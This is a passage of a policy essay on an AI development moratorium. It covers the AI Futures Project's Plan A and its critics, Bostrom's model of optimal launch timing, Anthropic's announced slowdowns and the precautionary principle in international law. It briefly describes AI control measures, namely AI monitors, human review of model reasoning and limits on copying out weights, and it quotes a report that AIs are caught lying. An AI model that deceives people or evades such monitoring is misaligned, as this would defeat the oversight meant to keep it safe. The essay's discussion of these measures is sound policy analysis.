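These systems might themselves be untrustworthy, so the plan relies on "control", meaning precautions designed to work even if a model tries to get round them. Staff would keep the systems in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Other AIs would watch everything the systems did and pass anything suspicious to human monitors, who could also read the models' written reasoning. Researchers would deliberately build some misaligned systems under tight security to see what they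 tried. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops at the level of human experts.

They also doubt that a longer stop would last. The START treaties on nuclear arms lasted about thirty years, and limits on computing power would weaken as chips and algorithms improved. If a deal is going to fail eventually, they would rather use the years while it holds to develop AI carefully than have the race resume from the same place in worse conditions. It is also uncertain whether even a five-year pause could hold.

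They acknowledge that much depends on these judgements. They say people should prefer a complete shutdown if they think that a deal would be stable and that stronger AI would either add little to safety research or bring more danger than help. The AI Futures Project conceded in the discussion under its announcement that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

### Early or late

Pausing early gives up the help of more capable systems. In an objection to Plan A, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 about making Mythos safe. Mythos is the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, answered that their recommendation is to scale up to the level of top experts "and only then pause", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the responses, *Introduction for and Reactions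 to Plan A* (2026). Tabarrok's question is harder for MIRI to answer because its ceiling is below GPT-4. MIRI's supporters can reply that researchers still do not fully understand models of that size and would have had plenty to study.

The value of a late pause depends on whether people could tell good safety research from bad. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that humans working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He expects that people would push on even if nobody could safely build a superintelligence with anything like modern methods. Still, he sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. This is an advantage of open research under a treaty, although leaders would see that evidence when their economies depended on expert-level AI.

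A late pause also leaves little room for error. In the authors' default forecast, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence. The interval should be longer under the deal, because the parties would control training and restrict dangerous research, but only while those rules held. Inspectors would also have to recognise when AI had reached the right level for a pause. Models improve unevenly, so a system could be far better than any human at AI research and still fail at tasks that an office worker finds easy. Someone would have to decide which abilities count, using the kind of tests that Scholefield, Martin and Barten describe as unreliable. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that the authors worry most about a harmful design getting through all the safeguards.

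Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested using a kind of bet to decide when to slow down or pause. People who disagree about AI would agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered super-pandemic, and would become much more open to a slowdown or pause if enough of them occurred within a set time. Sceptics could accept because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since developers have already rushed past several things that people once called red lines. Buterin's examples are also themselves disasters, and if an AI system became uncontrollable without any such warning, the agreement would never take effect.

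### The danger of stockpiling chips

The most detailed criticism of Plan A is Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026). Davidson is sympathetic to the plan and commented on a draft. The deal would hold back software while hardware piled up, and he compares the hardware to firewood stacked beside a fire.

He uses the authors' own figures, in which the world's stock of computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so it would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 and 625 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

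The last figure is probably too extreme. A commenter on a forum copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a project has. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, nobody can learn from it sooner. But even a few weeks would be very little time to discover a violation, confirm it and respond.

Davidson doubts that the threat of destroying chips would solve the problem. Detection might take days, and so might the attack itself. He is most worried that the injured country would decide not to attack. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each country from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would restrain the country that is supposed to enforce the deal, since it would lose its own data centres if it destroyed its rival's. It would also have to destroy its rival's chip factories and robots, which might by then make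 up most of the economy, because a rival that kept them could soon rebuild.

China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under the plan, it would have 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States 35%. Each country would also store some chips out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so China would hold 8% of this reserve and the United States 80%. If both destroyed everything else, China's computing power would fall from about half of the United States' to a tenth. Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without asking a human. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

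He would rather start by banning new chip factories and extra computing power while companies slowly improve their software. If this went badly, governments could still allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres. The argument for keeping this option open is strong and does not depend on his exact figures. However, getting more ability out of the same hardware may lead developers to systems that reason in a form people cannot read. Secret projects could also copy better software more easily than they could obtain chips.

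The authors knew of the problem before they published. Larsen argues in a supplement that building more data centres makes sense only if rapid scaling brings large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what happens inside them, and the threat of destruction is dependable. Davidson mainly criticises the last condition, and he thinks the authors are unsure which approach is safer.

### Who watches and who decides

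Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that the plan would build an apparatus that a repressive state could easily use for its own ends. He singles out the taps that inspectors would use on data-centre networks. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would give the public and other countries the same view.

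This is a fair point about research, but a weaker one about private life. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the blogger 1a3orn points out that the taps would expose people's conversations with AI as readable text. The plan reserves some capacity for services that do not store conversations. But the worldwide cap for services that firmly guarantee this is equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips, while the cap for those with no guarantee is a million times higher. One of the plan's authors answered that it would still work with a much larger private share, and accepted that governments might adopt a more authoritarian version.

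1a3orn's main objection is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Governments usually sign treaties to avoid settling disputes this way, and each of these two could cripple the other's economy if the call went badly. 1a3orn adds that radar can show missiles in the air, whereas the evidence that a rival was about to set off an intelligence explosion would be the opinion of experts who often disagree.

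The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better one, and thought even muddling through would improve on the present. That may be true of a dispute over one training method, but it is less reassuring about the restart, when one government might think its systems are safe in 2038 and the other might want to wait until 2050.

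## The case against a treaty moratorium and the alternatives offered

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts deaths during a delay as a harm of delaying, because a superintelligence that people could control might cure most of what kills them. If development restarted in 2050 rather than 2038, roughly 745 million people would die in the interim at the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom takes the danger of AI seriously, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* was an early warning about it. Other critics think a moratorium targets the wrong thing, or fear what governments would have to do to enforce one.

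### The people who would die waiting

People who want to stop AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Operating at once may be reckless, but the patient may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

His model includes only people alive today, and he values each by the years they have left. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live another 40 years. If superintelligence goes badly, everyone dies at once. If it goes well, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies about 1,400 years of life.

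If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a person can expect to live 40 more years without it, or 1,400 if the launch goes well. With a chance of disaster x, launching gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

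Governments can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In the model, one person in forty dies each year before the launch, and safety research cuts the chance of disaster by a fixed proportion each year. The best delay, t, is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the expression in brackets is about 1.07. The best delay is then about eight months. If the bracket comes to 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

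*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for a wide range of assumptions, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
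| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, long delays make sense only if the risk is high and research is slow but still useful. If research is fast, a short delay is enough. If research achieves nothing, waiting does not help, so the model's optimal choice is to launch even with an 80% chance that everyone dies.

When research reduces risk slowly, the model's results are sensitive to its other assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the optimal choice is to launch now. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the optimal delay is 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, launching now is optimal again. But when research halves the risk every year, the optimal delay is three to four years in all three cases.

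The model's optimal launch date also leaves a great deal of risk. One version includes that discount, the better quality of life and some reluctance to gamble with one's life, and starts from a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. In that version, the optimal choice is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone, about twice the risk that MIRI's researchers consider reason enough to stop.

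### When Bostrom would pause

Bostrom does see value in a short pause just before the launch of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Until AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it and have it help with their work. He therefore assumes a burst of progress, with the risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that.

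If AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by a tenth each year until then, the best pause after it arrives is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and three years for 80%. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A follows similar reasoning but would pause for five years. Bostrom's advice depends on a burst of progress that he assumes and nobody has yet observed.

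Bostrom's model conflicts with MIRI's position less than it appears to. For a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, the optimal wait is 35.5 years, and if the risk does not fall at all, the best choice is never to launch. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about values and still want a treaty that lasts for decades.

### What the model leaves out

Most objections concern whose interests count. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and others pointed out that living people also want their children to survive and the world to go on. A sum of life-years leaves out these wishes and counts the extinction of humanity as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Bostrom replied that people love their parents as well as their children, which favours an earlier launch. He added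 that he was examining one moral view among several and did not endorse it as the whole truth. His 2003 paper found that, if future generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development slowed, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison will probably take the paper as a case for speeding up.

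Some readers also asked why only superintelligence would extend lives. Bostrom agrees that medical advances would justify a longer wait. In the example above with a 50% initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.1 years if death rates fall to the same low level before the launch. Moratorium supporters can therefore answer part of his case by protecting medical AI, as MIRI's draft tries to do.

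### The growth a moratorium would forgo

A moratorium would also have an economic cost. Suppose more powerful AI raised world economic growth from 3% to 4% a year. Delaying that by five years would leave the world about 5% poorer in every later year than without the delay. With world output above $100 trillion, that is roughly $5 trillion a year. People who expect AI to have a larger effect on growth would put the loss much higher. Bostrom adds that the poor and the sick have the most to gain from an early success, and that a recession caused by a pause could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

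Longer lives are a stronger reason than growth alone to accept a risk of extinction. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone in any given year. How long society should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. In the model, people should accept far more risk if the AI also reduces death rates.

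Supporters of a moratorium reply that it would not stop economic growth from existing models. Under MIRI's agreement, companies could keep using these models and finding new applications for them. How much growth this would allow depends on whether the main constraint is the models' abilities or how well people have learned to use them.

### Institutions as the bottleneck

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They still consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" technologies, in *AI as Normal Technology*.

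Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. An AI might design a promising drug in days, but doctors would still need years of trials to find out whether it is safe and effective. They want researchers to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by running some tests in computer simulations, and whether regulators need new procedures. If they are right, an extra year of work on trials might save more lives than an extra year of progress in AI. That weakens both Bostrom's case for hurrying and the case for a moratorium.

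Kapoor and his colleagues argue that the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake as many of its executives, which is to assume that AI's abilities will decide the future. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing those abilities down. Kapoor and his colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever happens. They would put more effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. This could include patching software faster or keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack.

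The three have founded a research organisation, STABL, whose agenda includes testing whether AI can take over AI research. They think models are improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as code that must pass a test, than at open-ended work. In their first trials, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

Supporters of a moratorium have a good reply, which is that most of the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. An AI company needs no clinical trial or new law to use a better model in its own research, although it still needs chips and time for experiments. It could therefore build a dangerous system while hospitals were still learning to use an earlier model. A rejected paper shows what agents could do in 2026 but is weak evidence of what they will be able to do in 2028, and MIRI wants the treaty in place before anyone knows.

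They also doubt that resilience would help against an AI that works against people. Prospect quotes Kokotajlo, the head of the AI Futures Project, as telling the New York Times, "We're catching our AIs lying". A hospital can restore its files after an ordinary attack, but perhaps not if the attacker is better than its staff at everything they do. Resilience against lesser disasters is worth paying for with or without a treaty.

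### Harm from the treaty itself

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could make matters worse. Some concern timing. If governments stop too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If nobody heeds the warnings and nothing terrible happens, those who gave them may lose credibility. That loss of credibility has not happened so far. No leading company paused after the 2023 letter, but by September 2026 the heads of the biggest labs were asking for a slower pace.

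His worry about power is harder to dismiss. A government that enforces a moratorium has to know who owns large amounts of computing power and what they do with it. If consumer hardware became enough for dangerous systems, the government would have to monitor ordinary people's computers or give up enforcement. MIRI's limits on research are meant to prevent this, but they would require supervising scientists as well as machines.

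A national moratorium might exempt the armed forces, which would move AI work into secret military projects and make it easier for a small group to seize power. Bostrom thinks a well-inspected international ban could avoid this problem but would need a stronger enforcement system, which might itself become oppressive. An international ban would also leave nowhere in the world where development could continue, so a ban that officials called temporary could become permanent. Officials who are neither old nor ill can always wait a little longer, and Bostrom compares the delay to that of a swimmer who fully intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

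Advocates answer that a race towards superintelligence would also concentrate power, perhaps much more than a treaty would. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter called cousin_it warned that it is becoming more likely by the day that powerful people will get the AI to serve them and use it to rule everyone else forever. Some people would consider that outcome worse than death, and Bostrom's model does not include it. Both this argument and the fear that an inspectorate for data centres would grow into a world dictatorship are speculative. Advocates also say that governments can lift a ban, whereas extinction is permanent. Bostrom would reply that the deaths that occur in the meantime are permanent too.

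### Amodei's doubt that a pause would hold

Dario Amodei of Anthropic now supports a global pause in principle. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he wrote on 6 December 2026 that the American industry should not stop alone. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him considering a "truly global, verifiable pause". He put the chance of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try".

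Amodei also doubts that such an agreement would last, and thinks a looser global slowdown is more realistic. In that slowdown, democracies would control their companies and restrict what China can buy, while China would hold back its developers because the Communist Party sees powerful AI as a threat to its rule. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists the measures he favours: national regulation, chip export controls, limits on distillation (copying a model through its outputs) and faster adoption of safeguards by the labs.

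He hopes to gain only a short time. EconoTimes reports that these measures might provide one or two extra years for safety research in an optimistic scenario, with a smaller chance of more. AsiaOne gives a similar figure for the pause, "at least an extra year or two". This is much less than MIRI's possible decades, and it would satisfy only someone who thinks that researchers are close to solving the problem or that AI will soon solve it for them.

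His doubt also gives treaty supporters little reason to prefer the looser plan, since a pause that collapsed after two years would have gained about as much time as his own measures would if they went well. The plan also relies on China slowing down for its own reasons, with no promise to do so and no inspectors to check. Its advantage is that governments and companies can begin without China's agreement, and some already have.

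### What the companies have done since September

Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI firms to slow down, amid warnings that systems able to improve themselves could become hard to control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, later endorsed his essay. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes the leaders' statements as "commitments", but endorsing an essay does not bind a company to a date or a limit.

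On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

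Its third step applies to self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to impose longer restrictions, of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

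The waiting period is meant to lengthen the cycle in which one model speeds up work on the next. If a company produced a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by at most about 50%. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using the previous model during the wait.

These measures are a real burden for a company that sold its shares to the public on 19 November. But they are small compared with the six-month pause that the 2023 letter requested, and Anthropic can cancel them at any time. Campaigners for a treaty can fairly point to them as evidence that a leading developer considers the danger serious but will not go far on its own.

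### Licences, chips and copied models

National licensing would make the wait compulsory. A developer would need a regulator's approval before training or releasing a frontier model, so each model would be delayed while it was tested and any problems found were fixed. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that early government action was at least a year out of step with AI's progress, and he announced a legislative proposal from Anthropic on testing frontier models. Bostrom thinks a rule that allows AGI only once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but he thinks officials would find it hard to write precise enough criteria. MIRI thinks no regulator could yet write them. Licensing in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

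Export controls are meant to slow those developers down. A company that cannot buy advanced chips has to use fewer or worse ones, so its training runs take longer. At the rate assumed in MIRI's calculations, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, while 10,000 would take nearly four months. The controls can also apply to rented computing power. In early December, Bitdeer AI Cloud said it was restricting traffic from a group of countries on an American export-control list, according to EconoTimes.

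Chip controls lengthen the lead of the country that imposes them without slowing its own development. Its companies could then use that lead to pause and work on safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no international enforcement and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he also notes that the leading developers are now only months apart, so a company would have little time to pause, and nothing obliges it to pause at all. A government that sees the controls as an attempt to keep it behind may also be less willing to sign a treaty.

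Trailing companies can catch up more cheaply through distillation, in which a developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Leading companies can limit this by checking who their customers are, blocking accounts with suspicious patterns of use and hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning. Governments could make such copying illegal. These measures would slow trailing companies only while those companies depended on the leaders' models, and cannot protect models whose weights anyone can download. Large-scale copying is also hard to distinguish from heavy ordinary use.

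Both measures also protect Anthropic's business from Chinese competitors. This is a reason to have someone else judge how much the measures slow AI down, though it doesn't make them bad policy. Treaty supporters can accept them, because MIRI's agreement would also deny chips to countries that stayed out, and a longer American lead would give negotiators more time.

### A smaller treaty

Other proposals stop short of a full moratorium. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, by a signatory of the 2025 superintelligence statement, suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. AI that improves itself would need huge additions of computing power, so even a crude limit might cause a significant delay. Inspectors would not have to know what anyone was training. However, existing data centres would keep running, and developers could still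 make progress with better algorithms.

Although Bostrom warns about treaties, he is open to another small one. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, neither could safely stop alone. He suggests that both might then suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle.

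## Precaution as a principle of international law

Much of the argument over a moratorium concerns a danger whose probability nobody can measure. Since the 1980s, diplomats and judges have dealt with such dangers under the precautionary principle, mostly in environmental disputes. In the principle's most common form, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. If the principle already bound governments on AI, campaigners could argue that states have a legal duty to act before anyone has proved the danger.

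Waiting for proof of a danger is a poor policy if the proof would be the disaster. Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador, made this argument for small island states threatened by the sea during the 1991 climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes him to support its view that international law obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

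### How the versions differ

The most influential version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures". They can still reject a measure because it costs too much, and a poor country can do less than a rich one, since states apply the approach "according to their capabilities".

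A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners wrote a much stronger version in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public". Under it, people who might be affected should take part in the decision, and the options should include "no action". The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this version. Under the Charter, activities "should not proceed" while their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Neither document is legally binding, and the United States cast the only vote against the Charter.

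The European Commission wrote its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) for officials who must balance the freedom of industry against the need to reduce risk. CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* lists the Commission's six tests. A measure should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with measures already taken against similar risks. Officials should examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, review the measure as new data arrive, and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission hoped that these tests would stop governments from using precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism". The tests do not rule out a total ban, which the Commission accepted may sometimes be the only possible response.

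The Commission was less willing than the Wingspread group to shift the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, European consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, unless it is a medicine, pesticide or food additive. Authorities taking precautionary action may require the producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but they must decide this case by case.

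Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent, and early studies disagree about whether it poisons groundwater. Under the Rio version, the government could not delay protective measures just because the studies disagree, though it could reject measures that were too expensive. Under the Wingspread version, the factory would have to show that the solvent was safe before using it. An official following the Commission's tests might suspend use of the solvent, order the factory to pay for better studies, and review the suspension when the results came in.

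### Why act before there is proof

International law has long required states to prevent serious harm to their neighbours. The Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged crops and timber in the United States. The tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be the source of such damage, but it limited the rule to serious injury shown by "clear and convincing evidence". Precaution extends the duty to harm that is possible but unproven. If Canada had to control the fumes once they had ruined crops, it seems it should also have had to act on a credible warning of that damage.

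This extension also follows from the ordinary idea of taking care. The legal standard here is due diligence, which requires a state to make a reasonable effort to prevent harm but not to guarantee success. A government that disregards credible warnings is careless in the same way as a driver who hears the brakes grinding and drives on, even if no mechanic has yet found a fault.

Another justification for precaution is fairness to the people who bear the risk. Those who live near a hazardous plant may get none of its profits, yet they suffer the damage if regulators wait for proof. They are also badly placed to supply that proof. Druzin and colleagues report that in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests, the judge Christopher Weeramantry argued that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it. AI companies likewise know far more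 about their unreleased models than anyone outside.

### What courts have made of it

An early test of the principle came when the United States and Canada challenged at the World Trade Organization (WTO) the European Community's 1989 ban on imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Community argued that precaution was a general rule of international law. In its 1998 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to settle that question, noting that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". It also held that precaution could not by itself override the wording of a trade agreement. The Community lost because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment.

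The same ruling allows governments to act in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", without waiting for most scientists to agree.

*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, went further. It concerned the duties of states that sponsor companies to explore for minerals on the deep ocean floor. The Chamber said that two sets of mining regulations had turned Principle 15 from a non-binding statement into a binding obligation by incorporating it. Even where those regulations do not apply, it said, precaution is part of a sponsoring state's general duty of due diligence. A state breaches this duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" because the scientific evidence is insufficient.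 Riskier activities require more care, so a state must take more care over mining than over prospecting.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied similar reasoning to climate change. The General Assembly had asked what states must do to protect the climate, and the court answered that all states have duties to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. The duty of prevention applies before any harm occurs and becomes more demanding as the probability and seriousness of the harm increase. States must also regulate private companies and look for the scientific information they lack. The court quoted the seabed opinion and agreed that ignoring plausible signs of danger would breach the duty of due diligence. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) summarises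 the standard as a requirement that states do "their utmost".

Yet the court gave precaution itself a smaller role. It listed precaution, sustainable development and fairness between generations among the "guiding principles" for interpreting legal rules. It said that within the climate treaties these principles "do not constitute standalone obligations". A state can breach its duty of care by ignoring a plausible risk, but on this view precaution helps define that duty and does not create a separate one.

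### Whether it is customary law

Customary law generally binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. Neither ITLOS nor the International Court of Justice has held that the precautionary principle meets this test. In 2006 a WTO panel, in a dispute over genetically modified crops, noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as customary law. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw "a trend" towards recognising it. In 2025 the ICJ confirmed that the duties of prevention and cooperation are customary, but did not do the same for the precautionary principle.

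Legal scholars disagree about the principle's status and scope. Druzin and colleagues cite the textbook authors Philippe Sands and Jacqueline Peel, who see a strong argument that it is already customary law, and Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The EU's courts treat precaution as a binding principle and apply it to health and consumer safety as well. In the hormones case, the American government said that precaution was an "approach" and not customary law. Its view matters a great deal for AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States.

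The cases are best read as making precaution part of a customary duty, but not yet a customary rule of its own. The distinction matters little for a factory polluting a river, because its government has to take care either way. It matters more for AI, because the duty the ICJ described concerns the environment.

### A legal model for buying time

Trade law contains a much more exact form of precaution. The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. It normally requires governments to base import restrictions on scientific evidence, but Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally before they have enough. The restriction has to meet four conditions:

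- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the restriction on the pertinent information available.
- The government seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- The government reviews the restriction within a reasonable period of time.

A provisional restriction is therefore lawful only while the government uses the time to learn more. Japan lost a case on this point in 1999 over its requirement that exporters test their pest treatments separately on each variety of apples, cherries and some other products. The Appellate Body found that Japan had neither sought the information it needed nor reviewed the rule in time. It set no general deadline, because a reasonable period depends partly on how hard the information is to obtain. Japan could have obtained the information relatively easily.

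In 2003, in another case against Japan, the Appellate Body explained that scientific evidence is insufficient under Article 5.7 when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Uncertainty alone does not meet this condition, so a government cannot rely on the article if good studies exist but it still has doubts.

The EU eventually tried this approach with hormones. It had not defended its ban as provisional in the 1998 case, but in 2003 it made the ban provisional for five of the six hormones. A WTO panel rejected this defence because it found the evidence sufficient. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2008 because the panel's test was too strict, but it could not complete the analysis. The parties began to settle in 2009 with the ban still in place, which suggests that a legally provisional measure can last a long time.

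Negotiators could copy the structure of Article 5.7, which does not cover AI, for a moratorium on large training runs. The condition that scientific evidence be insufficient would be fairly easy to meet, since nobody can yet calculate the chance that a superintelligence would escape human control. Governments could use test results and incidents involving existing models as the pertinent information. The 1998 hormones ruling suggests that they would need such evidence, because the Appellate Body held that a risk assessment must deal with more than the theoretical uncertainty that science can never remove.

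The duty to seek information would change most existing proposals. The 2023 pause letter asked companies and independent experts to do safety research but could not make anyone responsible for it. A treaty on the WTO model would have to assign that research and probably pay for it. Some of the research might require building systems that the treaty prohibits, so the parties would have to make an exception for supervised experiments or accept slower progress.

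Parties could meet the duty to review without setting a restart date, by renewing the moratorium as long as the evidence remained insufficient and they kept trying to improve it. Even MIRI's open-ended agreement could work this way, and a reasonable period might be long, since MIRI's researchers think the control problem may take decades. At the WTO, however, exporters who lose money have a reason to press their governments to challenge a restriction that nobody has reviewed. An AI treaty would need a similar way for a party to complain that the others had stopped trying to improve the evidence.

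### Which elements AI meets

The possible damage is clearly serious enough, because human extinction is irreversible, as are many lesser outcomes in which people permanently lose control of AI. The argument is about whether there are "plausible indications" of such a risk. In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either by itself or through human misuse, and that the technology was outpacing scientific understanding, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

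Opponents dispute that this is evidence of danger. When California considered a law on frontier models in 2024, the industry group Chamber of Progress said it would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". But a threat can be plausible without being proven, and a warning from an official scientific panel is much closer to the "qualified and respected sources" in the hormones ruling than to fiction. Warnings about AI still have weaker support than those about climate change, a risk the ICJ called "indisputably established" and therefore subjected to a stringent standard of care. A court considering AI would have to weigh the extreme harm that is possible against its very uncertain probability.

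The principle may not cover AI. Principle 15 concerns environmental degradation, and the ICJ's two customary duties concern the environment. Druzin and colleagues argue for a wider reading because states have already applied precaution to food, chemicals and biotechnology, and because the early environmental declarations aimed to protect human life. That is a reasonable argument for developing the law, but no international court has yet accepted it for AI.

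An older rule, which is not limited to the environment, forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The ICJ applied it in 1949, when it held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The rule could apply to a government that sheltered an AI project it knew to be dangerous. It fits poorly when the government considers the danger unproven, because it covers only what a state knowingly allows.

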